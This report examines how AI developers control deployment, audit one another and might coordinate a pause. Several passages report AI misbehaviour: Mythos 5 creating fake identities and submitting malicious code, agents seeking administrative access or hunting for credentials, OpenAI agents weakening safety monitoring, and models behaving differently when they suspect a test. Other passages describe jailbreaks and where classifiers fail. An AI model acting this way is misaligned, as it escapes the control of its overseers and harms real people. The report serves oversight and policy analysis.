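Training and testing will leave some faults in a model, so people may have to catch them while the model is in use. Closed developers have an advantage here because their customers' requests run on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The developer can therefore decide who uses a model, keep records, block a request or switch the model off.

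### What closed access makes possible

A security firm that breaks into its clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses may want Claude to write the attack code, which Claude's ordinary safeguards would probably block. The firm can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The applicant shows photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the firm supplies its registration details and evidence of its expertise. If Anthropic approves, up to 75 of the firm's staff can use Claude for this work. A higher tier, for testing systems such as power grids, allows only 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

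OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, and each company vets its own applicants. Daybreak has a "Blue" tier for defensive work and a "Red" tier for approved organisations that do advanced testing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 2026 individual members also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device.

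Developers can also keep logs. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Some organisations are exempt, so Anthropic would have less to examine if an agent misbehaved at one of them.

Identity checks mainly guard against misuse. They do little about unintended behaviour, because a fault learned in training remains when an honest person uses the model. Logs can reveal the fault, so they are more useful, as is the power to block an action or withdraw the model.

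The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls once people have downloaded it. The developer can't recall the model or see what it is doing on other people's computers, and users can remove any step that requires their approval.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic intended to let defenders fix their software before attackers had equally capable models.

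Anthropic expected this head start to be short. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, predicted that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months.

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had reported 530 of the serious flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so the maintainers probably patched more later. But some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

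The limits on access failed almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks after the launch that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly had not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

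Glasswing kept the model away from most criminals for a time, but it could not stop competitors from building similar models, and choosing trustworthy users offered little protection against unintended behaviour. In July Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, a successor that Anthropic had also restricted to selected organisations. The institute is about as responsible a user as Anthropic could have chosen, yet *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

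A restricted release limits how often a fault can cause harm, but it can easily end before anyone has seen a rare fault. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 sessions. In a trial of 10,000 sessions, there is only about a 10% chance that this happens. If the developer then releases the model to everyone and users run 10 million sessions, it will happen about 100 times. Developers can reduce the risk of missing such a fault by admitting users gradually and studying the logs at each stage.

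Selective access also gives developers a new power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Common admission criteria could make those decisions more consistent, but they could also leave a firm rejected by one company unable to get access from any other.

### Withdrawing a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer the same day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The episode showed that a developer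 can withdraw a closed model from hundreds of millions of people within hours.

The reason for the withdrawal was less convincing. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The company argued that recalling models on such evidence would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. When access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but another developer could hardly use that as a test.

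Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily somebody could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A shared scale could help companies and governments agree on when to act, but this one measures only misuse through jailbreaks, so it would not cover an agent that attacked a company on its own initiative.

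A common trigger for responding to unintended behaviour would need other criteria, such as how much harm the model did, whether it carried on after recognising the harm, and how often it repeated the behaviour when researchers reran the case. Developers could also consider whether they can block the behaviour without withdrawing the whole model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, but this is much less disruptive than losing the model.

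Coordination would help most with the commercial cost of withdrawing a model. A company that acts alone may lose customers to competitors whose models have the same fault. If the companies had agreed on a trigger, then when one withdrew a model, the others would have to test theirs for the same fault and act if they found it.

### Does a person in the loop help?

Developers often rely on users to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

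A high approval rate is not alarming by itself, because most requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently pay attention to some decisions. However, many users stop Claude Code from asking. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

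Users manually approve fewer of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users in the same study also interrupted the agent more often. They still oversaw the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of checking each step.

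Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job with Claude Code. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

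| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Together they would have caught 943, so adding a person to the classifier would have stopped only six more. People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

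This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. The study had no group that did the same work without an agent, so we can't tell automation bias from boredom. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and real developers may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

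Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose which mode they used, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the employee had authorised the action. That version was also a Claude model, so it might miss some of the same problems as the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back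 to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

People less directly involved can also fail, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face attack. Nobody could have approved every step the hundreds of agents took. Human review is a weak safeguard when decisions are frequent and routine, but it probably works much better when an automated check passes on only the few that matter.

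### Common rules on when to ask

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Competition may push them to give it more. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so a developer whose agent stopped more often could lose customers. A common minimum level of human oversight would reduce that pressure.

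The rule should cover only a few kinds of action, because people quickly tire of approving things. Companies could require an agent to ask before it permanently deletes data, sends private information outside an organisation, uses a password or key that the user didn't give it, or changes its own permissions. Anthropic's classifier already checks for actions like these. In one case from the company's incident log, a user told an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

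Sharing these cases would improve the automated checks. Anthropic had only 52 real examples for its early tests because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it. Several developers together could collect far more. They could also use the Frontier Model Forum's existing channel to warn one another about behaviour to look for in their own logs. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent failed to log in and began searching for other credentials, and a competitor's agents may well do the same.

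### Models inside the company

Controls on customers start too late to cover a model's first users, who are usually the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it. Staff also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before customers could. Developers never release some other models outside the company. The US order in June covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, but by Anthropic's account it did not stop the company's American staff from using the models.

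Mistakes can be especially serious inside a developer because staff use its models to build later ones. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Another agent had to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to get full administrative control. A classifier stopped both actions, but outsiders can't tell how many similar ones it missed. Automated monitoring is also vulnerable to the agents it monitors. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

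Regulators need information to oversee the models that developers use internally, but they can only get that information through oversight, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to describe how they use a model internally, including to develop other models. But it doesn't specify what they should disclose about internal deployment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The paper proposes that developers report each internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

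Companies could agree to apply the same rules to their own staff that they apply to customers. They would first release a new model to a small internal group and log all of its use. Agents used internally would need a person's approval for the same dangerous actions as agents used by customers. If a model behaved badly enough to be withdrawn from customers, the company would also suspend it internally. This last rule would be the hardest to follow, because a developer that suspends its best model internally also slows its own research. Customers would not notice if a developer broke the rule, so the companies would need outside assessors with access to internal records.

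## Can anyone check that companies keep their promises?

Verification means getting evidence, beyond a company's word, that it is keeping its promises. Outside assessors are one way to do this. Competitors need the evidence quickly, because an agreement weakens when cheating takes a long time to discover. Anyone can check some promises from public evidence, but checking others requires the company's own records.

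### What inspectors would look for

| Promise | Evidence | Who could hold it | How a company could mislead | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To publish a document | The document and its date | Anyone | Write vaguely or leave out the worst findings | Few, because the company chooses the words |
| To test a model before release | Transcripts, scores and the exact version under test | An outside tester, a government institute or a standards body | Submit a different version, repeat a test until the model passes, or train it on similar questions | The abilities of an unreleased model |
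| To stay below a limit on computing power | Chip logs, electricity use, cloud bills and purchase records | A cloud provider or an inspector | Split one training run into several, or rent chips elsewhere | The size and timing of the next model |
| To follow or avoid a training method | Reward code, training data, saved versions of the model and a log of every run | An assessor inside the company | Keep a run off the list, or get the same effect through another reward | Most of what makes the developer's methods distinctive |
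| To restrict internal use | Access logs, permissions and records of what agents did | An assessor inside the company, or its staff | Run the model under another name or outside the logged systems | Research plans, and how much AI speeds up research |

A promise to publish is the easiest to check, but even an honest document can express more certainty than the company has. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version that expressed less certainty. The central estimate there was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public statement was defensible, but competitors would have wanted to know how close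 to a factor of two Anthropic thought it was, because its promises to delay development depend partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests happen only if the developer wants them. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to Britain's AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Outsiders could at least find out that this test had not happened.

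Promises about computing power, training methods and internal use are harder to check because an inspector has to establish what a company did not do. If developers agreed never to penalise a model for incriminating reasoning, an assessor could read the reward code for a training run and confirm that it contains no such penalty. But the company might have used the penalty in another run that it did not disclose.

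One way to look for missing runs is to compare the list with all the work the company's chips did. If the company has 500,000 chips and the listed work accounts for 95% of their time, hidden work could have used the equivalent of 25,000 chips. That is enough for a lot of training, so even fairly complete records can leave room for cheating.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit should give:

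- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
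- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust. It is not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

A company that distrusts its competitors worries most about deliberate deception, which only an AAL-4 audit would rule out. Audits can therefore do more today to catch carelessness than to check whether rivals that distrust each other are keeping an agreement. Catching carelessness is still valuable, because carelessness contributed to all the break-ins of 2026. Auditors conducting an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI in early July might have asked how its staff had handled the early alerts, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

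An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions, and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, return after a serious incident or a major release, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

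The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, so a company could pick a lenient one. Standard terms of engagement and a waiting period before people moved between a developer and its auditor would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. SAFA's founders plan to accredit auditors too, but without government oversight.

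Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if audits became routine. But they recognise that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". This may have happened in the chemical industry, where auditors checked management systems instead of pollution.

### Assessors inside the developers

Embedded assessors should be able to see how a model changes during training and how staff respond when it misbehaves. In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's pledge to give assessors access like an employee's, but the arrangements that followed differ a lot.

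Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Сизов (2026) gives many of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site. A month later, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these agreements as pilots. The table below draws on the terms Apollo Research and Transluce have published.

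| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, records and staff that suit an agreed subject; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| **People and time** | Six researchers, with ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
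| **Redaction** | Only narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information more generally, though OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo Research's reports just because it is unfavourable |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Both write their own reports and can explain how redactions affected them; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
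| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently |

METR can pursue a problem at Anthropic as far as its access allows, whereas OpenAI's assessors mostly have to stay within an agreed subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. The pilots may still expand, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

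OpenAI has chosen useful subjects, though. METR is to study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. This is a sensible place to look because the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose during development.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to look for signs of subversion, in which a model undermines the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the developer commits to a claim and the evaluator tries to verify or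 falsify it. Confirming the claim about internal use would take nearly complete logs, though a single log entry could disprove it.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was an internal model, and under Transluce's terms the public might learn nothing about a similar model. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but a competitor that had signed an agreement with OpenAI would not see them.

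METR's latest work at Anthropic gives some idea of what assessors can achieve. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined private data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

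METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can see which important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. The assessment is a poor guide to how the October arrangement's narrower terms will work, because it began before that arrangement and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it.

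Redaction is less of a problem for competitors than for the public. OpenAI doesn't need to see Anthropic's training data if an assessor it trusts confirms that Anthropic kept a promise. METR works with both companies, so it could apply the same standard to each.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give it free access and computing credit.

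METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After an earlier review of the company's February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

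Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Nuclear inspectors also had close ties to the companies they inspected, but they had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Nobody could force Anthropic or OpenAI to renew an assessor's access after a damaging report.

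There are also too few qualified assessors. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Companies that wanted to check one another could agree on those standards fairly easily, and would then know that assessors at different companies had seen the same kinds of records.

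### Accounting for the chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or lines of code. Yonadav Shavit set out how inspectors could use this fact in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the starting point for much of the later work. His system has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them.
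2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to show how it produced those weights. An inspector picks some fingerprints, asks which run each came from, and has part of that run repeated to see whether the result matches. This can happen on computers that both sides trust, so the inspector need not take away the data or the model.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that a company can't train on chips they don't know about.

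Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a hidden run used a fraction *f* of the chips, and each of those chips recorded at least one fingerprint. An inspector who examines *n* chips at random then has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of missing the run. If the run used 1% of the chips, an inspector who examines 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. If it used only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. The method is therefore much better at finding one huge run than many small experiments.

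Later researchers have tried to make such checks harder to defeat. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed putting a secure processor next to each AI chip to check that its work follows agreed rules, and sealing both in an enclosure that responds to tampering. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, so a government that defeated one would still have to get past the others. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But some of the technology did not exist yet, and nobody had tested other parts against a determined opponent.

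Brundage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about auditing in January 2026, when they called for pilots and research to make the two highest levels of assurance possible. Today, an inspector can use more ordinary evidence: the developer's records of which jobs ran on which chips, its electricity use and its cloud bills. Assessors can already examine some of this, as METR did at Anthropic. Cloud providers hold separate copies of some of the evidence, which makes it harder for a developer to falsify. But some providers also compete with the developers they supply. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, for example, so it would be better for Google to give the records to an independent inspector than to interpret them itself.

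Reinforcement learning makes the records harder to interpret, because much of the computing power goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests. A developer could claim that its chips were serving customers when they were training a new model. Shavit's fingerprints would help to tell the difference, because a model's weights change only during training.

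Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not measure how fast its AI models improve. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If that is right, a company could stay within a limit on computing power while its models improved twice as fast as before. A limit on pace would also have to cover the use of AI in research, and the evidence of that use is in companies' internal logs.

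### Models that recognise a test

Testing seems more direct, because it measures what a model does instead of how a company made it. But a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. In December 2026, AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's researchers came closer to measuring an effect by using tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They found this in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company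 gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of them. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there could be about seven times higher. A developer could report the test result truthfully and still badly mislead its competitors.

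Test recognition can also make behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to rerun AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers.

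A developer might dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test by arguing that the model thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Companies could adopt this as a common rule for scoring tests, which would stop a developer from explaining away its worst results.

A good test result is harder to interpret, and no scoring rule can fix that. Assessors would do better to compare test results with logs of the model's actual work inside the company, where its actions have real consequences. This is one reason access to internal records matters more as models improve. Apollo Research's plan to examine internal use at OpenAI should allow this comparison if the logs are complete enough.

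### Staff who might speak up

Employees may know about a broken promise long before an assessor finds it in the records. A researcher who has seen a training run that isn't on the official list can tell the assessor where to look, which is much faster than sampling chips. But employees will speak up only if they think they can keep their jobs.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff who work on serious safety risks from punishment by their employer if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, these provisions don't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, and breaking a voluntary agreement with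 competitors isn't necessarily a breach of the law. Companies could add a promise to their agreement not to punish anyone who reports a suspected breach to the agreement's auditor.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in the autumn of 2026 showed how contentious this can become. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The two had led the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

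OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not make the details public. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

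The three disputed this in a letter published on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports each person's explanation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety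 ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

The effect on other staff depends on more than who was right. The letter said that employees had become afraid to speak, and an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong has reason to be cautious with an assessor. Balesni's case is especially relevant to cooperation because his job included sharing safety work with other companies. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell assessors and competitors. They could also let an independent person review the dismissal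 of anyone who deals with either group.

### Could anyone verify a pause?

A coordinated pause would need most of these methods at once. The Anthropic Institute, which published *When AI Builds Itself*, wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and that each developer must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Both passages appear in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

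Companies could agree on a trigger now if they chose a visible event, such as a model breaking into an outside organisation's systems. This trigger would be crude and would work only if somebody noticed the event. Felstead describes a more preventive scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then do the same for similar models. Such tests exist, but the companies would have to agree on a pass mark and deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. A trigger based on the rate of progress isn't practical yet. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the test scores. If the companies had agreed to pause when the rate of progress doubled, the same assessment could have supported either side of a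 dispute about whether to pause.

Deciding when to lift a pause is harder. Ideally, developers would resume once they could show that their models were safe, but Anthropic's pre-release tests in 2026 gave no sign of misalignment as severe as what was later found. The scheme Felstead describes has the same problem, because work resumes when the model meets defined safety thresholds. For now, the companies could agree on a list of repairs that assessors can check, such as sealing every test environment and removing faulty training tasks, and resume once assessors confirmed that each developer had finished. Assessors can't yet confirm that such repairs have made the next model safe.

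No existing organisation is suited to judging whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. METR has much of the expertise but works at the companies' invitation, and SAFA had not launched by early December. Companies could sign contracts binding them to an outside panel's decisions, but their lawyers might object, because the notices and inspection records that made a pause credible could also be used to prove an unlawful agreement.

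Whether developers can confirm that the others have stopped depends on what they agree to stop. Assessors with METR's access at Anthropic could probably confirm within days that a particular large training run had ended, by checking the job records and whether the developer was still saving new versions of the model. A promise to stop all research that makes models more capable would be much harder to check, because small experiments use few chips and AI agents can do the work as part of ordinary programming. The assessors would also need access for the whole pause. Apollo Research's four months of access at OpenAI would not cover a six-month pause, and Transluce's access is even shorter.

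The Anthropic Institute also wanted developers in several countries to take part, which is the condition furthest from being met. American companies can invite the same assessors and give them similar access, but a Chinese developer would probably not let an American non-profit examine its training runs, and American developers would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. Verification between countries would therefore depend more on secure chips and monitoring devices, which aren't ready.

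## What competition law allows

Even if companies would keep an agreement and assessors could check it, it might still be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, which is what a joint slowdown in AI development would involve. Other kinds of safety cooperation are much easier to defend, but companies' lawyers have been cautious about those too.

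### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. These include fixing prices, dividing up markets and, usually, limiting output. For example, if three bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price will almost certainly rise, so a court would condemn the agreement without studying the bread market, even if the bakers' aim was to reduce obesity.

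Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

In a joint pause, developers agree to release fewer or weaker models than they would if they were competing. This is legally risky because it limits output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It made an exception for football because colleges can't play one another unless they agree on some rules, such as the number of players, but it still struck down the television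 limits under the rule of reason.

AI developers would find it hard to use the football exception, since none of them needs a competitor's agreement to build a model. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement. This may be the better argument, because an agreement to pause AI development would be new to the courts.

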